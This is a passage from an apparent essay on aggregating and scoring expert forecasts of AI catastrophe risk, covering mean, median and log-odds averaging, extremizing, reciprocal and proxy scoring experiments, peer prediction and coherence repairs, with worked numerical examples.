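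The formula also implies that making each judge less noisy helps a panel of 100 less than a panel of three. If s = 10, r = 0.5 and training halves the variance of the separate errors, the typical error of one judge falls from 10 points to 8.7. The typical error of a 100-judge average stays at about 7.1, because averaging had already removed nearly all of the separate error.

### Three averages of the same five estimates

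An organiser also has to choose how to average. The five estimates have a mean of 10% and a median of 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 7%. To calculate it, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. If a government thought a precaution was worthwhile only when the risk exceeded 8%, it would act on the mean but not on the other two.

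Changing one judge's answer shows how the rules differ.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 28% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| The 2% judge says one in a billion | 9.6% | 5% | 0.26% |
| The 28% judge says 90% | 22.4% | 5% | 12.4% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities with the mean, partly because the probabilities of exclusive events must add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the mean gives each a third. The mean is also right if one judge has already taken account of everything the others know and nobody can tell which judge that is. It also limits how far one unreliable judge can move the result, whereas a single reckless estimate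 of one in a billion can bring the geometric mean close to zero, and an estimate of exactly zero makes it zero.

The case for the geometric mean of odds starts with how it responds to new evidence. If a new test result doubles every judge's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so the organiser gets the same answer whether she averages before or after the news. The arithmetic mean lacks this property, since doubling the odds of its 10% gives 18.2%, but doubling each judge's odds and then averaging gives 17.0%. Defenders of the geometric mean also object that the arithmetic mean hardly changes when a judge answers one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, though the judge may have strong grounds for the smaller figure.

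The choice of averaging method can also follow from the scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the mean has the largest guaranteed gain over a randomly chosen judge under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the geometric mean of odds has the largest guaranteed gain. For the five judges, the geometric mean of odds beats the average judge's logarithmic score by 0.039 whether or not a catastrophe comes. It has no such guarantee under the Brier score, and would do worse than the average judge if a catastrophe came. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgment. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. An organiser who can never apply either score still has to decide which one reflects what she cares about.

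The median is the simplest defence against extreme answers, and *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends a rule of that kind when a panel includes poorly calibrated outliers. But the median stays at 5% whether the highest judge says 28% or 90%, even if only she has seen the decisive evidence.

When questions resolve, people can find out which rule works best by trying each one. One reply to the essay cites data from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where medians and averages of log odds consistently beat the mean. The rules disagree most on very small probabilities, but outcomes help least there because the events almost never happen.

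Taking the mean can also turn noise into bias, and on questions about rare catastrophes that bias is upward. Suppose the right answer is 1% and noise scatters the judges' estimates evenly around it on the probit scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Their median is 1%, and their average probit also converts back to 1%. But their mean is 5%, because an estimate near zero has much more room to move up than down. Adding more judges would not help, because the mean would converge on 5%.

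### Extremizing

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong if the judges hold different evidence. In an example from the same essay, two experts start from a 50% chance, each finds separate evidence, and each arrives at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, which together makes 9 to 1 against, or 10%. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the same two forecasts would combine to 50%.

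Extremizing means pushing an average away from a pivot, usually 50%, to allow for evidence that the judges do not share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that it requires choosing both the pivot and how far to push. The table shows the five-judge panel's extremized estimate for several pivots, starting from its 7% geometric mean of odds.

| Probability before any judge's evidence | Judges share all their evidence | Push of 1.73 | Judges' evidence is entirely separate |
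|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 1.1% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 7% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 7% | 8.9% | 24% |
| 1% | 7% | 25% | 99.6% |

In the last row, every judge has found evidence that raises the odds, by factors of about 2 to 38. If those findings were separate and free of noise, multiplying the factors would make a catastrophe almost certain. That assumption is implausible for a real panel, but the example shows how much the result depends on two quantities that the estimates do not supply.

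The factor of 1.73 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. They asked which rule for combining estimates does best in the worst case, assuming that each extra expert's information is worth less than the last. They measured each rule by the share it achieves of the improvement over the starting estimate that someone with all the experts' information could make. With five experts, picking one at random achieves 20%, averaging achieves at least 33.6%, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. If the starting estimate is known, pushing the average away from it raises the guarantee to 41.2%, using a factor that approaches √3, or 1.73, in large panels. Their proof covers plain averages of numbers, so the guarantee does not carry over to the table's figures, which apply the factor to log odds. They also prove that no fixed factor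 is best in all cases, since the push needed ranges from none when experts have identical information to a large one when their information is separate.

Forecasters normally avoid this problem by using past outcomes to decide how far to extremize. The usual method is to adjust an average and see whether it scores better on some set of data, which *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises as ad hoc. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a theoretical reason to extremize a little. If judges differ in how much they know, extremizing their average probit slightly is more likely to improve it than to harm it. It can still do harm on any given question, and the argument assumes that the judges' differences come from information. If the differences come from noise, extremizing magnifies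 an error.

### What each method gained in the tournaments

The best evidence on how these methods work comes from a study by Satopää and colleagues, published in its final form in 2023. They applied the BIN model to combined forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, treating each method of combining forecasts as a forecaster with its own bias, information and noise.

Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals 30 days before a question resolved, averaging their probabilities improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 through noise reduction. Averaging also added bias, by pulling forecasts toward 50%, and discarded information. These two effects worsened the score by 0.02, leaving a net gain of 0.05. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts removed most of the added bias, but Satopää and colleagues say nobody has a principled way to choose how many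 to drop before outcomes are known. They prefer averaging the probits, which reduced noise and left bias and information roughly unchanged.

Two more elaborate methods, Satopää's Bayesian aggregator for single questions and a prediction market, improved all three components. The aggregator got about half its gain from noise reduction. In the markets, traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if the event happened. The markets extracted the most information and improved on individual forecasters more than any other method that needed no past scores, though the comparison rests on one year of the tournament.

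The researchers also tried methods that learn from past results. One gave more weight to forecasters with good records and frequent updates, one used only the most recent forecasts, and a third, recalibration, shifted and stretched the average according to earlier outcomes. Recalibration accounted for nearly all the bias reduction and most of the extra information. At longer horizons it sometimes added noise, apparently because it had fit chance patterns in the earlier outcomes.

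The choice of method mattered much less for superforecasters. The statistical methods that needed no past scores showed no statistically significant differences, and averaging did as well as the methods that learned from past results, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise.

### Which gains survive without a track record

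| Method | What it improved in the tournaments | What it needs besides the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Noise, at some cost in bias and information | Nothing |
| Average of probits | Noise | Nothing |
| Bayesian aggregator | Noise, bias and information | The probability before the judges' separate evidence |
| Prediction market | Noise, bias and information | An outcome that pays the traders |
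| Weighting by past accuracy | Noise, and some bias and information | Scores on similar questions |
| Recalibration | Mostly bias and information | Outcomes of similar questions |

The last three rows don't apply to a question such as human extinction, unless an organiser borrows scores from other questions and assumes they carry over. Borrowing a few scores can be worse than borrowing none. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating experts' skills and correlations introduces its own errors, which is one explanation for why simple averages perform well when track records are short.

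The Bayesian aggregator will run on any set of estimates, but it may not improve their accuracy as it did in the tournaments. There, it usually pushed averages away from its assumed prior of 50%. Outcomes showed that individual forecasts had been too close to 50%, so this reduced bias. If a panel's average estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe were below 50%, the same push would lower it, which would help only if the panel had overestimated the risk.

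Satopää and colleagues' point that people are about equally ignorant of the distant future suggests that noise reduction may be most of what a long-range panel needs. If few judges have private evidence, most of their disagreement is noise and averaging discards little information. They advise giving forecasters a relevant base rate to reduce bias and then averaging their probits. The advice is sensible, but it extends findings from horizons of at most 60 days. Supplying a base rate is also risky for AI, because there is no accepted one for catastrophes caused by a new technology of this kind. An organiser who gives every judge the same mistaken base rate will narrow the spread of estimates and raise r.

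### Collecting the estimates separately

If r can't be measured, an organiser can at least avoid raising it. Ecologists developed the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") to get numbers from experts when data are scarce. *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* (Hemming) and *Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) describe its main steps. An organiser could adapt it to an AI risk question as follows, adding source lists and an averaging rule chosen in advance.

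1. The organiser recruits people with different training, employers and methods, and announces which averaging rule she will use.
2. The judges clarify what the question means. Each then investigates it alone and privately gives a best estimate with a range around it.
3. Each judge also records the base rate they started from and the sources that moved them most.
4. The organiser saves these first estimates and shows everyone the full set without names.
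5. A facilitator leads a discussion in which the judges compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question. They don't have to agree.
6. Each judge privately gives a second estimate, again without a name attached.
7. The organiser combines the second estimates and publishes both rounds.

Researchers have tried the procedure on questions whose answers later became known. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

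In step 1, the best expert to add is sometimes not the most accurate one. Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's 1978 result that a new judge can help more by lowering the panel's average correlation than by being accurate. The organiser of an AI panel has no accuracy scores to go by, but she can see where people trained and whom they work with.

She can use the source lists from step 3 to check whether judges relied on the same sources. If the judges who said 5, 5 and 10 percent all relied on one report, she might count them as a single judge at 6.7%, which would leave three opinions and raise the mean from 10% to 12%. How much to discount judges who share a source is another judgment that can't be scored, so she should publish both figures.

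Discussion can bring out evidence that only one judge had, and Satopää and colleagues recommend sharing information for that reason, since averaging works best when everyone has the same facts. But discussion can also spread one person's mistake. Suppose that before the discussion each judge's typical error, s, is 10 points and the correlation between judges' errors, r, is 0.3. A large panel then has a spread of 8.4 points and a typical error of 5.5 in its average. Afterward, every judge has improved, with s down to 8, but r has risen to 0.8. The spread has fallen to 3.6 points, while the typical error of the average has risen to 7.2. If s had instead fallen to 5 and r had risen to 0.5, the spread and the typical error of the average would both be 3.5 points. The organiser would see almost the same drop in spread in either case. Keeping the first estimates at least preserves a set that the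 discussion did not influence.

Judges who make their first estimates separately still share the influences they arrived with. Broomell and Budescu quote earlier researchers who listed the main ones as the same data, similar training and methods, published reports and open debate within a field. AI specialists share all of these, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. The organiser adds another shared influence by giving everyone the same question, because wording that brings one kind of catastrophe to mind can push all the private estimates in the same direction.

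## Experiments that score forecasters against each other

Collecting estimates separately keeps judges from copying one another, but it doesn't give them a reason to work hard. Someone who knows that no outcome will ever expose a careless answer may give the first number that comes to mind. Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters a reason to try, by awarding them a prize for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. The organiser can pay the prize as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100. Karger and colleagues expect that people trying to match careful forecasters will look for the true answer, as careful forecasters do.

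### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answers match, everyone wins a prize, and otherwise nobody does.

The game has three simple equilibria, or outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only their own answer. The three players can all say 0, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. The prize is the same in each case, and nobody knows beforehand that 500 million is the answer serious work would produce.

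Karger and colleagues add assumptions to single out the careful answer. They assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, that the prize is large enough to justify the work, and that everyone believes all who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million, and Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium left. Strictly, Bob and Charlie both saying 0 is still an equilibrium, because neither would win by switching alone, although they would gain by switching together.

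The argument depends on Anna's answer being predictable, whether or not it is good. If everyone knew that Anna always repeats the web-search figure, the same reasoning would lead Bob and Charlie to answer 100 million. It is also difficult to believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer on AI risk, since specialists and superforecasters argued about it for four months without converging.

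In the version meant for real use, forecasters form two teams, and each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. One hard worker is not enough to give the other team a reason to work hard, because one person in a team of twelve hardly moves its median. Most of the team has to work hard, or the other team has to expect it to. Karger and colleagues therefore recruit people with strong forecasting records. These people also have less reason to suspect the other team of bias and adjust their answers to match it.

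Private evidence is harder to deal with. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and gives the example of two people who earn a reward if they put the same label on a photograph. One recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts the other will, so her best choice is to write "lynx". A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has the same reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of twelve, the chance is 28%. Large teams don't help with evidence that only one person can have, such as an unpublished test result from inside an AI company.

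### A shared bias costs nobody money

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. Let θ be the right answer. Each forecaster puts in effort e and receives a signal, which is θ plus random error with variance 1/e. Her forecast f then costs her something in three ways: α(f − θ)² because she cares about the truth, π(f − f̄)² because the prize falls as she moves away from the others' average f̄, and the cost of the effort itself. Her best forecast is

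f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

Her signal is her best estimate of θ and, if the others report their own signals, of their average too. She therefore does best on both terms by reporting her signal honestly. Her expected loss from random error is (α + π)/e, so a larger prize makes more effort worthwhile, which brings the forecasts closer together.

This requires the signals to be unbiased. Suppose instead that every signal is off by the same amount b, perhaps because everyone relied on one report, and that nobody knows it. Each forecaster still reports her signal, and the average is now θ + b. Her report still differs from the average only by her own random error, because b is in both numbers and cancels, so everyone earns the same prize as before.

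Suppose the right answer to a question about AI catastrophe is 10%, but the shared report has left everyone with signals scattered around 4%, typically within a percentage point. The organiser sees forecasts close to 4% and pays as much as she would if they were close to 10%. If a larger prize halves the scatter, the average forecast is still 4%.

Suppose one forecaster finds the mistake in the report and concludes that the answer is 10%, but expects everyone else to stay near 4%. If she cares about the truth and the prize equally (α = π), her best answer is 7%. If she cares only about the prize, it is 4%. Under a Brier score on a question that resolves, she would expect to gain by saying 10%. So reciprocal scoring may discourage the one person who could have reduced the bias from giving her actual estimate.

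### Study 1: ten questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would be known within a month. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity they gave five values, the lowest of which they thought had a 5% chance of being above the outcome and the highest a 95% chance.

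The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions, each with five $100 prizes. In the Brier condition, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal condition, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, the researchers drew the winners at random. Another 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on actual outcomes.

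The table gives each group's median error in units of the control group's standard deviation, with the control group's average set to zero. Lower scores are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average error.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
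| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the middle estimate, the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and better than the control condition (p = 0.001). Across all five figures, it still did better than the control condition but worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). People paid to match a panel were thus about as accurate as people paid for being right, but slightly less accurate when they also had to express their uncertainty.

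Lehmann objects that Study 1 did not test reciprocal scoring, in which groups of similar forecasters predict each other. Ordinary participants predicted the answers of a panel of experts whom they had reason to think far more accurate than themselves. Lehmann considers this closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the missing outcome. The researchers also told these participants that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The control group was told to give opinions as they would among friends. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from those instructions.

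The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved and had prizes at stake on these ones, so their forecasts were tested against outcomes in a way that forecasts about extinction cannot be. The vaccination question for India shows why that matters. The control, Brier and reciprocal groups nearly agreed despite their different incentives, with median forecasts of 221, 225 and 231 million people, while the superforecasters' median was 247 million. The superforecasters were much more accurate, with a median error of −0.99 against −0.23 to −0.33 for the other groups.

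### Study 2: two teams and thirteen COVID-19 policies

Study 2 used reciprocal scoring as intended. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. The final sample included 22 of them. They forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first with no sudden change in policy and then under eleven policies and two bundles, each assumed to take effect immediately. A policy's estimated effect is the difference between the forecasts with and without it. Participants worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions within their teams for the rest of the two-week period. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median.

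The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Together they expected a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent about 27,500 deaths in 2020, a federal mask mandate to prevent about 21,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none. They expected a bundle of the stay-at-home order, the mask mandate and free masks to prevent 48,000 deaths. This is less than the sum of the three separate effects, about 65,000, as it should be if the measures' effects overlap.

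This agreement shows that another team recruited in the same way would probably have given a similar ranking. That matters because a ranking that changed with every new team would be little use to a government. But both teams drew on the same published models, medical papers and news, so a mistake in those sources would have reached both.

The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, and the forecasters put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000. By 29 September the country had reported nearly 317,000. A well-calibrated panel will sometimes be this far off, and both years belong to one pandemic, so the two misses count as little more than one. Still, nothing in the teams' agreement on the policies indicated that their death forecasts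 would be too low.

Karger and colleagues also compared the policy rankings with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the teams had expected. Several other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, but the orders studied were often looser than the one the teams had assessed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even a perfect match with the best published study wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters might have found that study and repeated it. He had settled on the same study when he researched the topic.

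In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, by about 15% on average. Seven people gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three mentioned having information that the other team might lack. The theory predicts these distortions, but they seem to have been small among people with strong records and a reputation to protect.

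### Replacing the missing outcome

Proxy scoring drops the second team and scores each forecast against a combination of the others. Let q be the true probability, p a forecast and c the combined estimate. If c is right on average and its errors have nothing to do with p, then

expected value of (p − c)² = (p − q)² + variance of c

The variance is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to the truth gets the best expected score. But if c is too low or too high by b, the first term becomes (p − q − b)², and a forecaster who is off by the same amount in the same direction gets the best expected score.

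Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, found a way to correct for a faulty stand-in when its error rates are known. Suppose that someone has a noisy signal of whether an event happened, and that it is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. A forecaster said 70%, so her Brier score should be 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. The rule gives her

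- (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.043 if the signal is "yes"
- (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.623 if the signal is "no"

If the event did happen, the signal is "yes" 80% of the time, and her average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same Brier score she would have got from the real outcome. The same calculation gives 0.49 if the event did not happen.

The divisor, 0.6, is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the organiser has only the forecasters' reports, she has to estimate those rates from many questions. Liu and Chen assume that the forecasters' errors are independent given the outcome and that she knows something about the base rate. On AI catastrophe, the method fails if she uses the panel's majority view as the signal. The signal would always be "no", so its error rate would be 0 without a catastrophe and 1 with one, and the divisor would be zero.

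### Asking what others will say

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people's answers will be distributed. Roughly, the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel says "yes" and the panel expected only 15% to, those who said "yes" gain credit. The method assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief and then receives one private signal. It also needs a large group and categorical answers.

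Researchers testing the truth serum usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring, as Lehmann documents. Most of these tests therefore have not tested the serum's mathematics. The statement alone has a large effect. In one experiment, people said on average that they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who actually had to donate gave 44%. People told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that the statement is not strictly true, since honest answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the model's assumptions hold.

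Such a promise helps when people know the true answer and are tempted to hide it. The problem with judges of AI risk is mostly that they may be sincere and still wrong. Lehmann describes only one application to long-range forecasting in detail, and it went badly because the scores made little sense. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. For oil prices in Australia, an expert would have earned a high score by predicting a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, but a negative score by predicting a rise in between.

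Scoring people against each other can also make answers worse. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), players received simple signals and earned money when their reports matched in certain ways. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people on a flat fee were more truthful. However, the flat fee had an advantage because reporting a signal took no effort. Lehmann concludes that organisations should not adopt these methods yet, and that new ones need to be shown to work better than simply asking people for their opinion.

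Some results from 2025 are more encouraging. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the real one, and let them do extra unpaid work to draw another marble. People who earned money by predicting other people's answers did more of this work than people on a flat fee, but less than people who could bet on the real outcome. In a study of low-probability events by Atanasov, Karger and others, proxy scoring improved accuracy over simply asking, and did about as well as the Brier score. These experiments are closer to the problem of catastrophe, but every marble was genuine new evidence, and the low-probability study needed outcomes to measure accuracy. Neither study shows what happens when extra work means reading more of the same reports.

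### Finding good forecasters before questions resolve

Peer scores can also help choose whose forecasts to use. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested this in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* on 14 sets of forecasts with known outcomes, from the Good Judgment Project, a later US government competition and a group of MIT studies. They scored every forecaster with five methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring, without using the outcomes. For each question they then averaged only the forecasts of the best scorers, keeping a tenth of the participants or ten people, whichever was more. The table shows the paper's Brier scores, converted to the usual scale from 0 to 1. For the extremized average, Wang and colleagues averaged the log odds and doubled the result, which moves the forecast further from 50%.

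| Questions | Simple mean | Extremized average | Mean of the best peer scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 data sets | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.111 to 0.115 |
| Four Good Judgment data sets | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 to 0.044 |
| One MIT data set (90 questions, 20 people) | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.261 to 0.268 |

Choosing forecasters by peer score beat the simple mean overall and was more dependable than extremizing. All five methods gave similar results. But on the Good Judgment questions, extremizing everyone's average did just as well, so choosing the best people added nothing beyond what bolder forecasts would have. On the MIT data set in the last row, the chosen forecasters did worse than both the whole group and someone who always said 50%. The majority was right on only 62% of those questions, so agreement with the group was a poor sign of skill.

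Lehmann calls tests on old data "fruitless" as evidence about incentives, because the forecasters in those data had earned rewards for real accuracy. The tests are stronger evidence that peer scores can identify good forecasters, but most people in these data had answered dozens of questions. Wang and colleagues also warn against using the method when forecasters confer beforehand or are machines trained on similar data. AI risk panels usually confer, and a panel of language models would have similar training data.

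Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) combine outcome scores on resolved questions with peer scores, which compare forecasts on open questions with other forecasts. In old tournament data, this combined score predicted people's eventual accuracy better than their past results alone, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. The peer scores predicted accuracy very well in one tournament and barely at all in another, and Lehmann notes that the researchers don't explain the difference.

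A short test can give an earlier indication of forecasting skill. According to the blog Telling the Future, it normally takes about 100 questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and the original Good Judgment Project needed nine months to do it. A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a Forecasting Proficiency Test that accounts for more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. The test includes some real forecasting questions that take a month or more to resolve. Its reasoning tasks, which participants can finish at once, account for about 40% on their own. These tasks include continuing a pattern, updating a probability on new evidence, and recognising that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones.

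An organiser could use the test to screen an AI risk panel, since people who confuse 9 in 100 with 1 in 10 would add noise to any estimate of a small risk. However, Himmelstein's team validated it on forecasts that resolved, so a high score shows skill at that kind of question but can't show that someone has the right view of AI.

### Extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament

In March 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring on existential risk. When asking a question that will take decades to resolve, an organiser would also ask each team to predict the other's answer, and could return a score within days. Karger and colleagues advised treating such scores "warily" and trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be checked. A narrower spread of forecasts is not enough to show that noise has fallen, because the spread also narrows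 when forecasters follow each other more closely.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how well the participants in the 2022 tournament predicted each other's forecasts, a skill they call intersubjective accuracy. Participants who were better at this gave very different estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct from any cause by 2100 than those who were worse at it.

| Group | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
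|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The simplest explanation is skill. In the experiments above, people with good peer scores were usually more accurate on questions that later resolved. If the same is true here, the low estimates deserve more weight. The experts who understood the other participants best gave estimates close to the superforecasters' median of about 1%.

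Carelessness could produce the same pattern. People who answer hastily, or who aren't used to very small probabilities, may give rough estimates of both the risk and other people's answers, and rough estimates of a rare event tend to be too high. If so, the high estimates are partly noise and discounting them would improve the average, but being good at predicting others would not show special insight into extinction.

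But the gap could also appear if neither group knew anything about the true risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. The median expert estimate was about 6%. Suppose each expert guesses that the median lies halfway between their own estimate and 6%. An expert who says 32% then guesses 19% and misses by 13 points, while one who says 1% guesses 3.5% and misses by 2.5 points. Nobody below the median can miss by more than 3 points, but those far above it can miss by much more. So whatever the true risk is, the worst predictors will all have high estimates and the best will include many low ones.

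An expert with good evidence of danger might rank among the worst at predicting her colleagues' forecasts if she wrongly assumed that they had seen the same evidence. The tournament's resolved questions can show whether people who predicted others' forecasts well were also more accurate about the near future. Giving the best predictors more weight would lower the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from about 6% to about 1%. To justify that, an organiser has to assume that the people who best understand the panel's opinion are also the least likely to share its mistakes.

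## Experiments with consistency checks

A consistency check compares a forecaster's answers with one another, rather than with other people's as peer scores do, so an organiser can apply it to a single person and to questions that will never resolve. For example, someone who thinks human extinction by 2100 is more likely than the death of a billion people by 2100 has made a mistake, because extinction would include a billion deaths. It is less clear whether correcting such mistakes brings estimates closer to the truth.

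### A repair that always improves the total score

Suppose a judge puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the chance of no catastrophe at 85%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 90%. Raising each by five percentage points improves her total Brier score by 0.005, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

| Forecast | Brier score if no catastrophe comes | Brier score if it comes |
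|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| No catastrophe, 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Original total | 0.0250 | 1.6250 |
| Catastrophe, 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| No catastrophe, 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Repaired total | 0.0200 | 1.6200 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every inconsistent set of forecasts has a consistent alternative with a better total score in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti had begun the study of this guarantee using the quadratic score. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to some rules that do more than add up the scores of separate forecasts.

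For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. The judge's two forecasts can be plotted as the point (0.05, 0.85). Every consistent pair lies on the line where the coordinates sum to 1, and so do the two possible outcomes, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The total score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The point on the line nearest the forecast is (0.10, 0.90). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each outcome by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

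In effect, this judge has given two estimates of the risk: 5% directly, and 15% by implication when she put the chance of it not happening at 85%. The repair takes their mean, 10%. As with averaging two people's estimates, the gain is certain, but it doesn't show whether either estimate is close to the truth.

The guarantee also covers only the total score. If no catastrophe comes, the repaired catastrophe forecast scores 0.01, worse than the original 0.0025, but the improvement in the other forecast more than makes up for this. The repair doubles the catastrophe estimate from 5% to 10%, but nothing shows that 10% is nearer the truth than 5% or 15%. The judge may have thought hard about the 5% and given the 85% for no catastrophe carelessly. Changing only the 85% to 95% would also make her consistent, but it would worsen her total score from 1.625 to 1.805 if a catastrophe came.

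The best repair also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a consistent pair scores better than the original whether or not the catastrophe happens if it gives the catastrophe a probability between about 9.9% and 11.2%. Under the logarithmic score, the range is about 8.7% to 10.1%. The repair that improves the logarithmic score equally in both outcomes is 8.8%, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds of 5% and 15%.

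The benefit of making forecasts consistent is less certain with larger sets of questions. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites experiments in which students forecast terrorism as a whole, and also attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by others separately. On average, the forecasts for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the forecast for the whole. Suppose a panel did the same with AI, giving 10% for a catastrophe of any kind, 12% for one that starts with deliberate misuse and 12% for one that starts any other way. The nearest consistent forecasts are about 14.7%, 7.3% and 7.3%. This raises the overall risk by almost half without any new evidence. If naming the causes reminded the panel of real dangers, 14.7% could still be too low. If it only made the dangers more vivid, the original 10% could already be too high. Wording also affects the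 answers to surveys on AI risk.

The other half of Predd and colleagues' theorem matters more for AI risk. If a set of forecasts is consistent, no other set scores at least as well in every outcome. A judge who gives an event a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening is consistent, and so is a judge who says 60% and 40%, so only the outcome could show which of them scores better.

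### Weighting people by their consistency

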